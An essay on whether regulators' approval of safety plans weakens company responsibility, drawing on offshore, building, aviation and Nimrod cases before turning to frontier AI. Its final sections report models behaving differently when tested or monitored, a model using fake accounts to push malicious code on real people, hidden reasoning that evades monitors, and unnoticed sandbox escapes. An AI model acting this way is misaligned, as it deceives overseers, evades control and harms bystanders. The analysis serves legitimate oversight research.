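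A Norwegian-style consent would suit some features of frontier AI. Officials could assess how a developer tests its models, responds to warnings and decides to stop, without reconsidering every update. This is close to Ball's proposal to oversee the whole company. But such a consent would give the public less protection against a single dangerous release of model weights, because a company with good procedures can still make an irreversible mistake.

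Norwegian experience doesn't prove that consents produce more responsible companies than approvals, because Norway also has strong unions and a long tradition of cooperation between employers, workers and the state, which helps internal control to work. Mansfield (1992) made a similar point about copying British onshore safety cases offshore, where differences in regulatory history, working practices and safety culture could be as important as the physical differences and are harder to assess.

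### What the British evaluations found

HSE evaluated the new regime in 1995, before the transitional period had ended. It did two studies itself and contracted three more, on managers, costs and workers, to a research company at Aberdeen University. Companies had spent an estimated £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion on the safety case rules by the end of 1995, near the bottom of the range HSE had forecast.

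The researchers questioned 16 platform operators and five owners of drilling rigs. Managers generally supported the safety case and said it had focused attention on the most important risks. One said the regulations "forced us to go back to first principles". But only nine of the 21 companies said the regulations had directly influenced their safety management systems. Of the other 12, ten named the Cullen report as the main influence. Some managers thought the shock of Piper Alpha itself had mattered most.

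These influences are hard to separate. Companies had known since 1990 that acceptance would be required, so some of what they did in response to the report may have been preparation for the rules. But a company may also improve its safety without a law after seeing a competitor's platform burn.

HSE's records show more directly what the assessors achieved. By the end of March 1995 they had raised 588 issues serious enough to prevent acceptance, or possibly prevent it. HSE analysed the responses for a limited sample of safety cases:

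| What happened after HSE raised an issue | Share of issues |
|---|---|
| The company made a tangible safety improvement | About 10% |
| The company clarified its argument | 45% |
| The company supplied more information | 45% |

Some of the improvements were substantial. One operator replaced six mooring lines on a floating platform after HSE questioned what would happen if the mooring system failed. Others added fire protection to escape routes or redid their risk assessments. Individual changes cost between about £10,000 and £8 million. The owner of one drilling rig failed to show that the rig's risks were tolerable, withdrew its case and stopped offering the rig for work in Britain.

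Roughly nine in ten of the sampled issues led only to better paperwork, so critics of approval can fairly ask whether it was worth the effort. HSE answered that companies had done more thorough assessments from the start because they knew an expert would read them, and that this indirect effect might be as large as the direct one. Carpenter and Ezell make the same argument about drug approval. The argument is plausible, and several managers agreed with it, but HSE acknowledged that the effect was hard to measure.

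In the evaluation, HSE compared the estimated risk before and after the planned improvements at 13 installations whose safety cases contained enough data. The expected number of deaths fell by 70%, from 4 a year to 1.19. These were predictions by the companies and their contractors, not counts of accidents. Three old platforms accounted for 82% of the reduction, and their owners were also rebuilding them for commercial reasons. HSE warned that the safety case rules were unlikely to be the only cause.

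Accident records can't settle the question either. In the three decades after 1992, no British platform had a disaster comparable to Piper Alpha. But if such disasters struck at random once every 25 years on average, there would still be about a 30% chance of having none in 30 years. Deaths from falls, lifting accidents and helicopter crashes are more frequent, but they are weak evidence about the major hazards that safety cases address.

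Leaks of oil and gas are a better indicator, because a large leak can lead to an explosion. HSE began collecting detailed data on them only in October 1992, after Cullen recommended it. The data can show whether leaks became rarer under the new regime, but not whether they were already becoming rarer before it, which a comparison with the old system would require.

A later study of the chemical industry, done for HSE in 2006, had the same difficulty. Hopkins quotes its finding of "no direct evidence" that the COMAH rules were reducing the risk of major accidents. The researchers added that they would not expect statistically robust evidence, since such accidents are so rare.

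Supporters therefore rely on expert opinion. Hopkins cites Wilkinson, a former British regulator, who reported in 2002 that nearly all managers and most workers at hazardous sites thought safety cases had been very successful. Fitzgerald and Breen concluded in 2010 that the problems came from poor implementation and did not discredit the approach. People who have worked in a regime for years know it well, but many also have a stake in it. And if every failure counts as poor implementation, no accident could count against the approach. If governments repeatedly fail to staff the regulator properly, that is a weakness of the model, even if the model would work well with better staff.

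The British record therefore gives reasonable evidence that requiring acceptance can make companies examine their risks, at least when the requirement is new, but little evidence about whether they still examine them as carefully 20 years later.

### The Montara blowout

Australia also requires safety cases offshore. Officials there had approved the plans for a well in the Montara field, in the Timor Sea, that blew out in August 2009 and leaked oil and gas for more than ten weeks. The crew escaped and nobody died.

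The operator, PTTEP Australasia, had suspended the well earlier that year and moved the rig to other work. A government commission of inquiry traced the blowout to defective cement near the bottom of the well. The company's own records contained signs of the problem, but it had not tested the cement properly. It had also planned to install two pressure-tight caps as further barriers, but workers installed only one. When the rig returned in August, they removed that cap and did not replace it, and the well blew out within a day.

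The Northern Territory's resources department had approved PTTEP Australasia's well plans. The commission concluded that the department had scrutinised the plans too little and that its relationship with the company had become too comfortable, but it still held the company primarily responsible. In 2012 the company pleaded guilty to four charges and a court fined it A$510,000, so the approval had not relieved it of its legal duty.

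It is harder to say whether approval had made the company less careful. Its mistakes were elementary, and a company that ignores evidence in its own records might do so under any system. But the approval clearly failed as a check. A competent official who had asked how the company knew the cement was sound could have exposed the problem months before the blowout.

The approval also covered only part of the operation. A separate national regulator handled safety cases and worker protection but was not then responsible for well integrity. The weaker of the two regulators therefore oversaw the most dangerous equipment on the site. Australia later made a single national body responsible for safety, well integrity and environmental management.

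American oversight of frontier AI is similarly split between the National Security Agency and the Commerce Department. If one agency cleared a model, the other might assume that someone had already examined the danger. The federal bills that would put a single regulator in the Commerce Department could avoid this if the regulator had staff who could tell a sound safety plan from a bad one.

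## What happened when officials signed off on buildings and aircraft

The Montara inquiry could show that officials had approved a bad plan, but not that their approval had made the company less careful. Showing that effect requires evidence of what people in the company believed the approval did for them. The investigations into the Grenfell Tower fire, the Boeing 737 MAX crashes and the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod found some evidence of this kind by questioning the people involved or obtaining internal records.

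Approval dilutes responsibility when somebody skips a check because they expect the official to do it. If an official misses a mistake that the company would have made anyway, the approval has not helped, but it has not made the company less careful. Better inspectors would miss fewer mistakes, but they might also make dilution worse, because companies have more reason to rely on a good inspector.

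### Grenfell Tower

A fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, killed 72 people on 14 June 2017. Builders had recently refurbished the tower with cladding and insulation that turned out to be dangerous. The work needed approval from building control, the council department that checks whether it meets the building regulations. Building control issued the completion certificate on 7 July 2016, according to *Failures of Statutory Process*, the architect Paul Hyett's expert report for the public inquiry.

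The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report*, published in September 2024, concluded that the need for approval should have exposed any errors in the design or materials before work started, but it did not. Inside Housing's *Grenfell building control inspector ‘fell below the standards of a competent surveyor’* reported that the council's surveyor, John Hoban, approved the specifications for the cladding and insulation without reading them in full.

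Sounes, an architect at Studio E, which designed the Grenfell Tower refurbishment, told the inquiry that checking the drawings against the regulations was not an architect's role. He had understood that building control was "primarily responsible for confirming compliance", according to Inside Housing's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry recap*. He had chosen the insulation because he had seen it on many other jobs and assumed it complied.

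This is nearly a textbook case of diluted responsibility. The architect did not check because he thought the official would, and the official approved products without finishing reading their specifications.

But Studio E also relied on other firms. A week later, Sounes said he believed that Rydon, the main contractor, was responsible for confirming compliance, according to Inside Housing's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry diary week four*. His colleague Crawford had not questioned the cladding subcontractor's drawings, which left out cavity barriers, the parts that stop fire from spreading through the gap behind the cladding. The inquiry found that the contractor had assumed that "someone else was responsible for matters affecting fire safety", as quoted in CMS's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Final Report*. The inquiry called this a "merry-go-round of buck passing", according to Osborne Clarke's *The Grenfell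 Tower Inquiry Phase 2 Report and its potential impact* (2024). It criticised the government and the council as well as the firms.

In a chain of firms like this one, each can pass responsibility to the next whether or not an official gives final approval. Building control gave them one more party to rely on. Abolishing it would have removed the architect's first excuse but not the second. The witnesses also faced blame, so they had a reason to say that the job was someone else's.

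The government had already commissioned a wider review of building safety from Judith Hackitt, a former chair of the HSE. In *Building a Safer Future*, Hackitt (2018) wrote that the industry's main motive was to build as quickly and cheaply as possible, and that it was unclear who was responsible for what. She also wrote that regulators often did not enforce the rules, and that when they did, the penalties were too small to deter anyone. She described the result of these problems as a "race to the bottom" in the industry.

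This diagnosis supports part of the Robens tradition. Hackitt wrote that the principle of making those who create a risk own and manage it had a "clear and demonstrable" record in workplace safety. A 1975 decision had kept building safety outside the HSE's remit, so the principle had never fully applied to the safety of people living in finished buildings. Hackitt also thought detailed rules and guidance would "prevent those undertaking building work from taking responsibility for their actions".

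Yet Hackitt recommended official approval as well as clear duties for the client, designer, contractor and owner of each high-rise building, with a joint regulator to hold them to account. Taylor Wessing's *Hackitt recommends new regulatory regime for high rise residential buildings* (2018) explains that the regulator would have to approve a project at three "gateway points" before work could proceed or residents could move in. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the owner would need a safety case for the occupied building and would have to review it at least every five years. Five years is also the longest interval allowed offshore.

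Hackitt thought the old system had failed because nobody took responsibility for the risk and because the official check was weak. The inquiry agreed six years later. It recommended that contractors on higher-risk buildings need a licence, and that a senior manager of the main contractor give a personal undertaking with each application to start work. The undertaking would make it harder for that manager to claim later that the job belonged to building control.

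### The building gateways

Parliament adopted much of this in the Building Safety Act 2022. A company that wants to build or substantially alter a high-rise residential building in England needs the Building Safety Regulator's approval before work starts (gateway 2) and again after it finishes (gateway 3). The Act is a rare recent example of a government introducing prior approval in an industry while naming the companies responsible for the risk.

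Hackitt had expected some people to fear that the change would slow house building, but saw "every reason to believe that the opposite will be true". Early results did not match her prediction. In November 2025, decisions on repairs to existing buildings were taking 44 weeks, and the regulator approved only 32% of applications, according to the Building Safety Regulator's *Building control approval application data* (2026). The regulator's *Building control approval application data* (2025) shows that it had decided on 22,768 new homes in the period to 22 December and approved 15,117, about two thirds.

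The delay to repairs matters most for safety, because people keep living behind dangerous cladding while the owner waits for permission to replace it. An approval requirement can therefore delay a safety improvement as effectively as it delays a hazard. Offshore operators have a smaller version of this problem when they wait for the regulator to accept a revised safety case.

The approval rate across all types of gateway 2 application rose quickly in 2026. It was 67% in the 12 weeks to 29 March, according to the Building Safety Regulator, and 82% in the 12 weeks to 1 August, according to Fire Safety Matters' *Gateway 2 approvals continue to rise reports BSR* (2026). It reached 92% in the 12 weeks to 1 November. By then, the median approval for a new building took 20 weeks and the median decision on repairs took 32.

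These rates leave out applications that never reached a decision. Between 9 February and 1 May 2026 the regulator made 323 decisions and approved 71%, but it classed another 298 applications as invalid or withdrawn, according to NFRC's *BSR Update* (2026). If those count as unsuccessful, about 37% of the applications closed in that period were approved.

At gateway 3 the reasons are clearer. The regulator made 42 decisions in the 12 weeks to 1 November, and in 11 of them it ruled the application invalid because it failed basic checks, for example by leaving out safety documents that the law requires. A company that took responsibility for its risks would have had those documents anyway. Applicants could have felt less responsible, sending in incomplete work and letting the regulator find the gaps. It could equally be that companies hadn't yet learned what a new regulator wanted.

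The regulator must also check many small jobs. Internal refurbishments made up 54% of its gateway 2 decisions in the latest figures. In 12 weeks it received 470 new applications of this type and decided 218, and it had 1,116 open, so the backlog in that category was probably growing while the headline approval rate rose. A frontier AI regulator that had to approve each significant model update could develop a similar backlog.

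It's hard to tell why approvals became more common. Applicants may have improved, since the regulator reports that well-prepared applications move about 50% faster than poor ones. Officials may be giving more help with weak applications, which they now reject if applicants "cannot" bring them up to standard. Or they may have become more lenient because the country needs homes. The regulator reports its figures partly as the number of homes that have cleared the gateway, which gives it a reason to welcome a high approval rate.

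Nobody can yet say whether the regime produces safer new buildings. By November 2026, no new building that had passed gateway 2 had reached its final assessment, and the regulator had not yet published enforcement data. Smaller buildings remain under the older system. The Building Control Independent Panel, an official review, found that this system was split between about 300 local authority bodies and several private providers, had too few staff, and enforced the rules rarely and unevenly. It also said that many risks begin in design and construction rather than in building control.

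### The Boeing 737 MAX

At Grenfell, the official worked for a separate organisation from the companies, but in American aviation some of the people who check an aircraft for the government work for its manufacturer.

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea in October 2018, and another, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people in total. In both, a faulty sensor triggered new flight-control software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down repeatedly until the pilots could not recover. Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled. The software relied on a single sensor at a time, and most pilots did not know it existed.

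The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must certify every new aircraft design, approved the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff after an 18-month investigation, describes the approval process. US law lets the FAA delegate checks to qualified employees of the manufacturer, who are supposed to act in the FAA's interest. The FAA meant to delegate well-understood, low-risk work and keep the novel and safety-critical parts for itself. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks on the MAX to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87%.

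The delegated staff, called authorised representatives, knew several things that the FAA did not:

| Date | What happened at Boeing | What reached the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and found the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes four seconds. | Nothing, as far as the committee could find, although at least four representatives knew of the result |
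| June 2013 | Staff planned to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to an existing system. A representative agreed. | Limited information about MCAS, presented as a change to the existing system |
| March 2016 | Managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power at low speed. Hours later, Boeing asked to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. | The request, which it granted. The officials who did so did not know about the redesign. |
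| June 2016 | After a test flight, a representative raised concerns about faulty sensor readings. Colleagues discounted them. | Nothing; the representative did not pass the concerns on |
| August 2017 | Boeing found that a warning of disagreement between sensors did not work on most of the aircraft. | Nothing until after the first crash |

According to the minutes of the 2013 meeting, the staff aimed to avoid a "greater certification and training impact". Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737. Southwest had 200 firm orders and an option on 191 more, so such a requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

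*Certified Safe* concedes that this danger of concealment also exists for AI. But a purely voluntary system would not have removed Boeing's motive to avoid simulator training. If the FAA had had no say over training, Boeing could have sold the aircraft without simulator sessions. The need for approval gave Boeing a reason to conceal, but it was also the only thing that might have stopped the company from skipping the sessions.

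Boeing denied concealing the software, telling the committee in September 2020 that its employees had repeatedly disclosed MCAS to the FAA by name and described it as new. Findings by an international team of aviation authorities give this some support. The team found that the FAA was not completely unaware of MCAS, but that the information had gone in fragments to disconnected groups of officials, so nobody could see what the whole system would do. Boeing also argued that it had relied on industry-wide assumptions about how fast pilots react. The committee replied that Boeing's own 2012 test had shown these assumptions could be wrong.

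Some of Boeing's failures to inform the FAA broke no rule. Boeing was not required to share the test result, for example. Both Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. The committee took this as clear evidence that the regulatory system was flawed, since a "compliant airplane" had crashed twice in five months. It concluded that Boeing had failed in designing the aircraft and that the FAA had failed in overseeing Boeing and certifying the aircraft, partly because the FAA had become too close to the company.

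The committee also argued that aviation's excellent safety record had made both organisations complacent and encouraged a culture that equated compliance with safety. This is almost the same as the dilution claim, and the sensor warning is the best evidence for it because it concerns what Boeing did after certification. The FAA's rules did not require the warning, but Boeing had included it in the approved design, so every MAX had to have it. When Boeing discovered that the warning was faulty, it planned to wait until 2020 to fix it, and a representative consented. Boeing had delivered about 200 aircraft with the fault by the time of the first crash. As of September 2020, the FAA had not penalised the company for this.

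An accepted plan binds a company only if somebody enforces it. The Boeing case shows that even a legal duty to follow the plan, like the one in Britain's offshore rules, may achieve little when the company employs the people best placed to report a breach. In a 2016 Boeing survey of its own representatives, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure.

Airlines and pilots also relied on the approval, assuming that the manuals described the aircraft. Boeing's chief project engineer approved the 2016 redesign without knowing that MCAS used a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had struggled with it. He told the committee he had relied on his engineers' advice. So an approval can weaken the effort that goes into it even when both parties work for the same company.

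The evidence points more to weak approval than to too much of it. In February 2017, a month before the FAA certified the 737 MAX, unions representing FAA staff warned against a plan that they said would cut engineers' involvement in certification oversight by 60%. They thought it contradicted human nature to expect a company with large sums at stake to judge its own compliance correctly every time, and that later audits were unlikely to find what it had missed. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure later sought to strengthen certification, and by the end of September 2020 it was considering a bipartisan reform bill (*Opening Statements from Chairs DeFazio and Larsen During Full T&I Committee Markup*, 2020).

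The closest parallel in current AI proposals is independent verification under the MONITOR Act. The verifiers would not be the developer's employees, but they would face some of the same pressure if developers could choose and pay them.

### The RAF Nimrod

The Nimrod, a military patrol aircraft, had no outside regulator to check its safety case, but it had the kind of independent adviser that many AI proposals recommend.

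Nimrod XV230 caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006 and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems, a defence company, had drawn up the safety case with a project team at the Ministry of Defence, and the research company QinetiQ had acted as independent adviser, according to extracts in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, blamed all three in his 2009 report.

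BAE left 40% of the hazards in the safety case "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", as quoted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. The fire hazard that mattered most, around a hot-air duct, was in both groups. But at handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the project team and QinetiQ the misleading impression that it had completed the task and that they could sign it off.

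The project team should have noticed that the safety case was unfinished, which anyone could have seen by counting the open hazards. But the team had given the work to a relatively junior person, did not read BAE's reports carefully, and signed off the safety case. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risks and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

The people involved became careless mainly because the Nimrod had flown for 30 years. They assumed that it was "safe anyway", and the safety case became a paperwork exercise, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. The safety case had taken four years to produce and was "virtually worthless as a safety tool", according to Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*.

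The Nimrod case is therefore weak evidence that official approval causes carelessness, because the carelessness came first. It is stronger evidence that requiring people to write a plan and have it signed can lead them to write a document just to get the signature. The adviser probably made things worse by making the document look independently checked. The accord between the White House and AI companies also relies on outside auditors, and a company that mainly wants to show it has an auditor could end up with the same kind of document.

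Small businesses can produce plans like this too. London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* compares the Nimrod safety case with the food safety plan of a butcher whose mishandling of bought-in products caused an outbreak of illness. Inspectors had visited but missed that the plan claimed quality awards the butcher did not have, gave physically impossible cooling times, and left out the bought-in products.

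### The trouble with studying disasters

An investigator who looks only at disasters at approved sites will find a failed approval every time, however well approval works in general, because these are by definition the disasters that approval did not prevent.

Suppose regulators approve the plans of 1,000 plants and leave 1,000 similar plants alone. Over 20 years, 5 of the approved plants and 10 of the others have a major accident. Approval would have halved the risk. But the five inquiries at approved plants would each describe an official who missed something and a company that was reassured by the official's approval. Readers of those inquiries could easily conclude that approval was useless or harmful.

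Accidents that approval prevents leave little evidence. In the 1990s, the owner of a drilling rig could not satisfy the HSE and withdrew the rig from British waters. Nobody held an inquiry into whether this had prevented an explosion.

Conclusions about aviation certification depend heavily on which cases are counted. The FAA reported in August 2018 that deaths per 100 million passengers in American commercial aviation had fallen by 95% in 20 years. From 2010 to 2018, US airlines had one passenger death while operating more than ten million flights a year. Manufacturers did much of their own certification for most of that time. So the system that certified the MAX was also in place during one of the safest periods in the history of transport. But these figures cover only US carriers and therefore leave out the two MAX crashes. They also don't show how much of the safety came from certification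 rather than from better engines, training or accident investigation.

Case studies show that approval does not guarantee safety, and how it can go wrong in practice. In the Grenfell case, there is testimony that a professional left a check to an official, which accident rates could not reveal. But case studies don't show how often this happens, or whether the harm from companies taking less care because of approval outweighs the benefit of officials catching mistakes.

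### What happens when companies only have to plan

To measure a rule's effect, researchers need many companies, including some the rule does not cover, and an outcome more common than a disaster. They have all of these for American pollution prevention laws. Some states required manufacturing plants to plan how they would reduce toxic pollution, and others did not. Plants report their toxic chemical releases to a federal database, the Toxics Release Inventory.

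Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used these differences to study what she calls management-based regulation, which requires companies to work out their own targets and methods instead of following ones set by the government. She looked at the quantity of toxic chemicals that plants released, how many chemicals they reported, and whether they took steps to prevent pollution. Plants under planning laws cut their total releases by more than other plants did, and were more likely to reduce pollution at its source, for example by changing a process to create less waste.

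This is the best statistical support for the Robens tradition so far. Companies changed what they did when the law required them to plan, even though it did not specify what the plans had to achieve. This also suggests that American state laws on frontier AI could improve developers' behaviour without official approval of their safety plans.

*The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a working paper published by Brandeis University, reaches a similar result with a different method. It uses differences in the timing and features of states' programmes to estimate their effects. It finds strong evidence that such programmes can affect pollution, and a significant effect from the federal Pollution Prevention Act of 1990.

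One reason to be careful about applying this to AI is that plants report their own releases, so a fall in the figures could partly reflect a change in reporting. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a working paper, warns that closer monitoring could raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can check them. If a plant had been under-reporting, a stricter regulator could make its pollution appear to rise.

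Toxic releases are also a routine by-product, so a plant can see within a year whether its plan to reduce them worked, and wasting less material often saves it money. A frontier developer gets no such yearly feedback on its plan to prevent catastrophic misuse of its model, and may lose sales by following the plan.

These studies mainly compare plants that had to plan with plants that did not, so they can't separate the effect of approving a plan from the effect of writing one. A researcher would have to compare plants whose plans needed official approval with similar plants whose plans did not, ideally before and after a state changed its rule. Even a large data set could mislead, because governments tend to demand approval for the most dangerous activities, as Britain does for nuclear sites and offshore platforms. Approved companies might therefore have more accidents than unapproved ones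 even if approval had made each of them safer.

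## Whether a regulator could judge a frontier AI safety plan

Nobody has measured how much official approval affects how careful a company is, but it must matter whether the official can tell a good plan from a bad one. The surveyor at Grenfell approved specifications he had not finished reading, and the Nimrod's independent adviser let an unfinished safety case through. Both gave other people a reason to stop checking, although neither had checked much.

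Suppose that one safety plan in five has a serious flaw, and that the regulator never rejects a sound one. If its assessors catch 80% of the flawed plans, only about 5% of the accepted plans are flawed. If they catch 10%, about 18% of the accepted plans are flawed, barely below the 20% among unreviewed plans. The company gets the same acceptance letter in both cases. If the letter leads it to take less care, the public gains a real check in return when the assessors are strong, but almost nothing when they are weak. Diluted responsibility therefore does the most harm when the assessors are weak.

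### What assessors of platforms and reactors can rely on

An offshore assessor can start from accidents that have already happened. On Piper Alpha, for example, gas leaked and ignited, and the fire spread to other pipes. Because engineers know this sequence, a company can estimate how likely each step is. If a platform has a large leak once in ten years, one leak in 100 ignites, and the fire-water system fails one time in 50, a burning leak with no fire water should happen about once in 50,000 years. The assessor can compare the leak rate with the records HSE has kept since 1992, ask for the pumps' test results, and look up the engineering standard for the pipework. The platform also changes little from year to year, and the operator has to submit any material change.

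Nuclear assessors have similar help and a long tradition. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965. Help and tradition don't guarantee a good decision, as the officials who approved the Montara well plans showed.

For a frontier model, most of the numbers needed to estimate the risk are missing. To make a biological weapon with a model's help, someone would have to get past the model's safeguards, obtain help they could not have found elsewhere, and then succeed in a laboratory. Developers and governments can measure parts of this. According to the UK government, the AI Security Institute's testers needed minutes to find a general way around one model's safety rules and several hours for a later generation, although they could still bypass every system they tested. But there is no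 record of how many people try to make such weapons, or how many of them would succeed with a model's help. Experts still disagree about what steps would lead to a model escaping its developer's control.

### The state of AI safety cases

Researchers have been trying since about 2024 to apply safety cases to frontier AI. Anthropic and Google DeepMind mention them in their safety frameworks, and staff at the AI Security Institute have written sketches and templates for particular arguments, such as that a model cannot help with a cyberattack. Feakins and colleagues at the University of York compared this literature with safety assurance, the field that produces safety cases in older industries.

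Their main criticism is that AI safety cases usually begin when the model is finished. The developer tests the model, finds nothing dangerous and argues that it can be released. In older industries, a safety case starts with the design and continues until the system is retired. Aircraft engines are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". An AI developer following this approach would also have to explain, for example, what it removed from the training data and how its managers weighed the risks of a new design before building it.

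Feakins and colleagues also found mistakes in how the arguments are built. One template links the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack directly to the evidence, with no argument in between. An assessor most needs that missing argument, because it should explain why the results are enough to support the claim. The results may fall short if, for example, the testers tried for too short a time or real attackers have better tools.

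AI researchers have justified safety cases by pointing to their long use in dangerous industries. Feakins and colleagues argue that this record doesn't support AI safety cases unless the researchers adopt those industries' methods. They warn that safety cases written without those methods could become "paper safety", documents that merely confirm a decision already taken.

The three authors recommend their own field's methods, and they criticise research prototypes, not documents that any regulator has accepted. They also acknowledge that the AI researchers' testing methods are rigorous. A harder problem is that an engineer usually knows which design choices make an engine strong, while an AI developer finds out much of what a model can do after training it. An assessor could therefore learn from a full history of the model's development how careful the company had been, but would still need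 the tests to judge whether the model was safe.

### Tests that models can recognise

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, from its tests of unreleased models, that several properties that let people monitor them were weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) wrote in the technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some were weakening faster than the institute's researchers had expected.

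The institute found that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96% of cases. The German consultancy ctsd concluded in *KI-Modelle* (2026) that the model behaves differently in tests and in real use. The 96% figure doesn't show this by itself, since a model may suspect it is being tested and still behave as usual. But the institute also found that models sometimes perform differently depending on whether anyone is monitoring them, according to the Chinese news report *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026).

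Anthropic has checked its own audits for signs that models behave differently when they suspect a test, using tools that read a model's internal activity. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, treating the situation as a test appeared to affect something the model did, compared with 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. cheema (2026), who collected these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complained that the company gave little indication of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. A regulator would need to know, because a clean audit result is weaker evidence of safety if models behave better when they suspect a test.

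An accident in one of the institute's own tests shows how hard such results are to interpret. In July 2026, the institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and some of the model's safeguards turned off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). It used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

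Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the exercise in simulation. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated too. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They advised evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model seems to think the test is a simulation.

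Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was because of improved training or because the models realised they were being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Two well-informed organisations can therefore disagree about what a good result means, though a bad result is still informative. This is a difficulty for an acceptance regime, in which the company asks for permission based on good results.

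A developer can also argue that it will catch dangerous behaviour after release by having another AI system monitor the model's actions and written reasoning. According to 凤凰网, the institute found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing down any reasoning, problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about six minutes for earlier models. A monitor that reads the model's written reasoning would miss this work.

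In another experiment, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what they can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, a version of Mythos 5.2 without its usual safeguards refused to try in 64% of runs. When it did try, it escaped unnoticed 45% of the time, compared with under 15% for earlier models. Overall, it escaped unnoticed in about one run in six. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

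An assessor would also have to ask how the company tested its monitor. UK AISI's red team, which plays the attacker, found that the same monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on how testers had generated the attacks (*Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading*, 2026). A company could honestly report the lower figure, and an official who didn't know to ask about the method would accept it.

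Measuring what models can do is also getting harder, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), a November 2026 study by METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models. Public models can now complete, about half the time, tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. To measure how long such tasks take people, testers must have people do them. Having two people do each of 50 tasks that take 30 hours would require 3,000 hours of expert work, and a better model may make the tasks too easy within months. Anthropic's best task-based tests are already too easy, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of that report.

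### What an outside evaluator saw at Anthropic

From August to October 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. This is probably the closest anyone has come to doing what a frontier AI regulator would have to do.

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), a private version was less certain. It gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher true figure as plausible. METR used the private numbers to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July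 models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

Anthropic could have defended its wording as literally accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2. Only an assessor with the underlying figures could see what such a sentence leaves out, so an official who received only the public version would have had no grounds to object.

METR then made its own estimate of how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Most of the team thought the rate on well-specified tasks was about twice what it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, but said that 1.3 times or three times would not have surprised them. Their range was wide even though they had access to internal data and to the researchers who produced it. METR wrote in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the evidence had several plausible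 interpretations.

The public saw little of that evidence. Anthropic redacted more than half of what METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check. METR said that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

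METR could see the redacted material but couldn't publish it. A regulator would often be in the same position, because it would hold trade secrets that it couldn't publish. When it accepted a plan, the public would have to trust its competence without being able to test it, so a weak regulator's acceptance could be mistaken for a strong one's. METR's terms suggest a partial remedy, because they gave it the right to say that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's conclusions depended on the redacted material.

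METR's access also depended on Anthropic's goodwill. The company could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models themselves. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication of a lighter review released in October, though it didn't redact anything (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). A regulator with statutory powers would not need to accept such terms.

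### A model, a plan or a company

An approval system also has to keep up with model releases. Claude Opus 4.6 came out less than three months after Opus 4.5, and Mythos followed two months later, as Todd pointed out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* METR took eleven weeks to examine one question at one company. If a regulator needed that long for each model, it would still be reviewing one when the company submitted the next.

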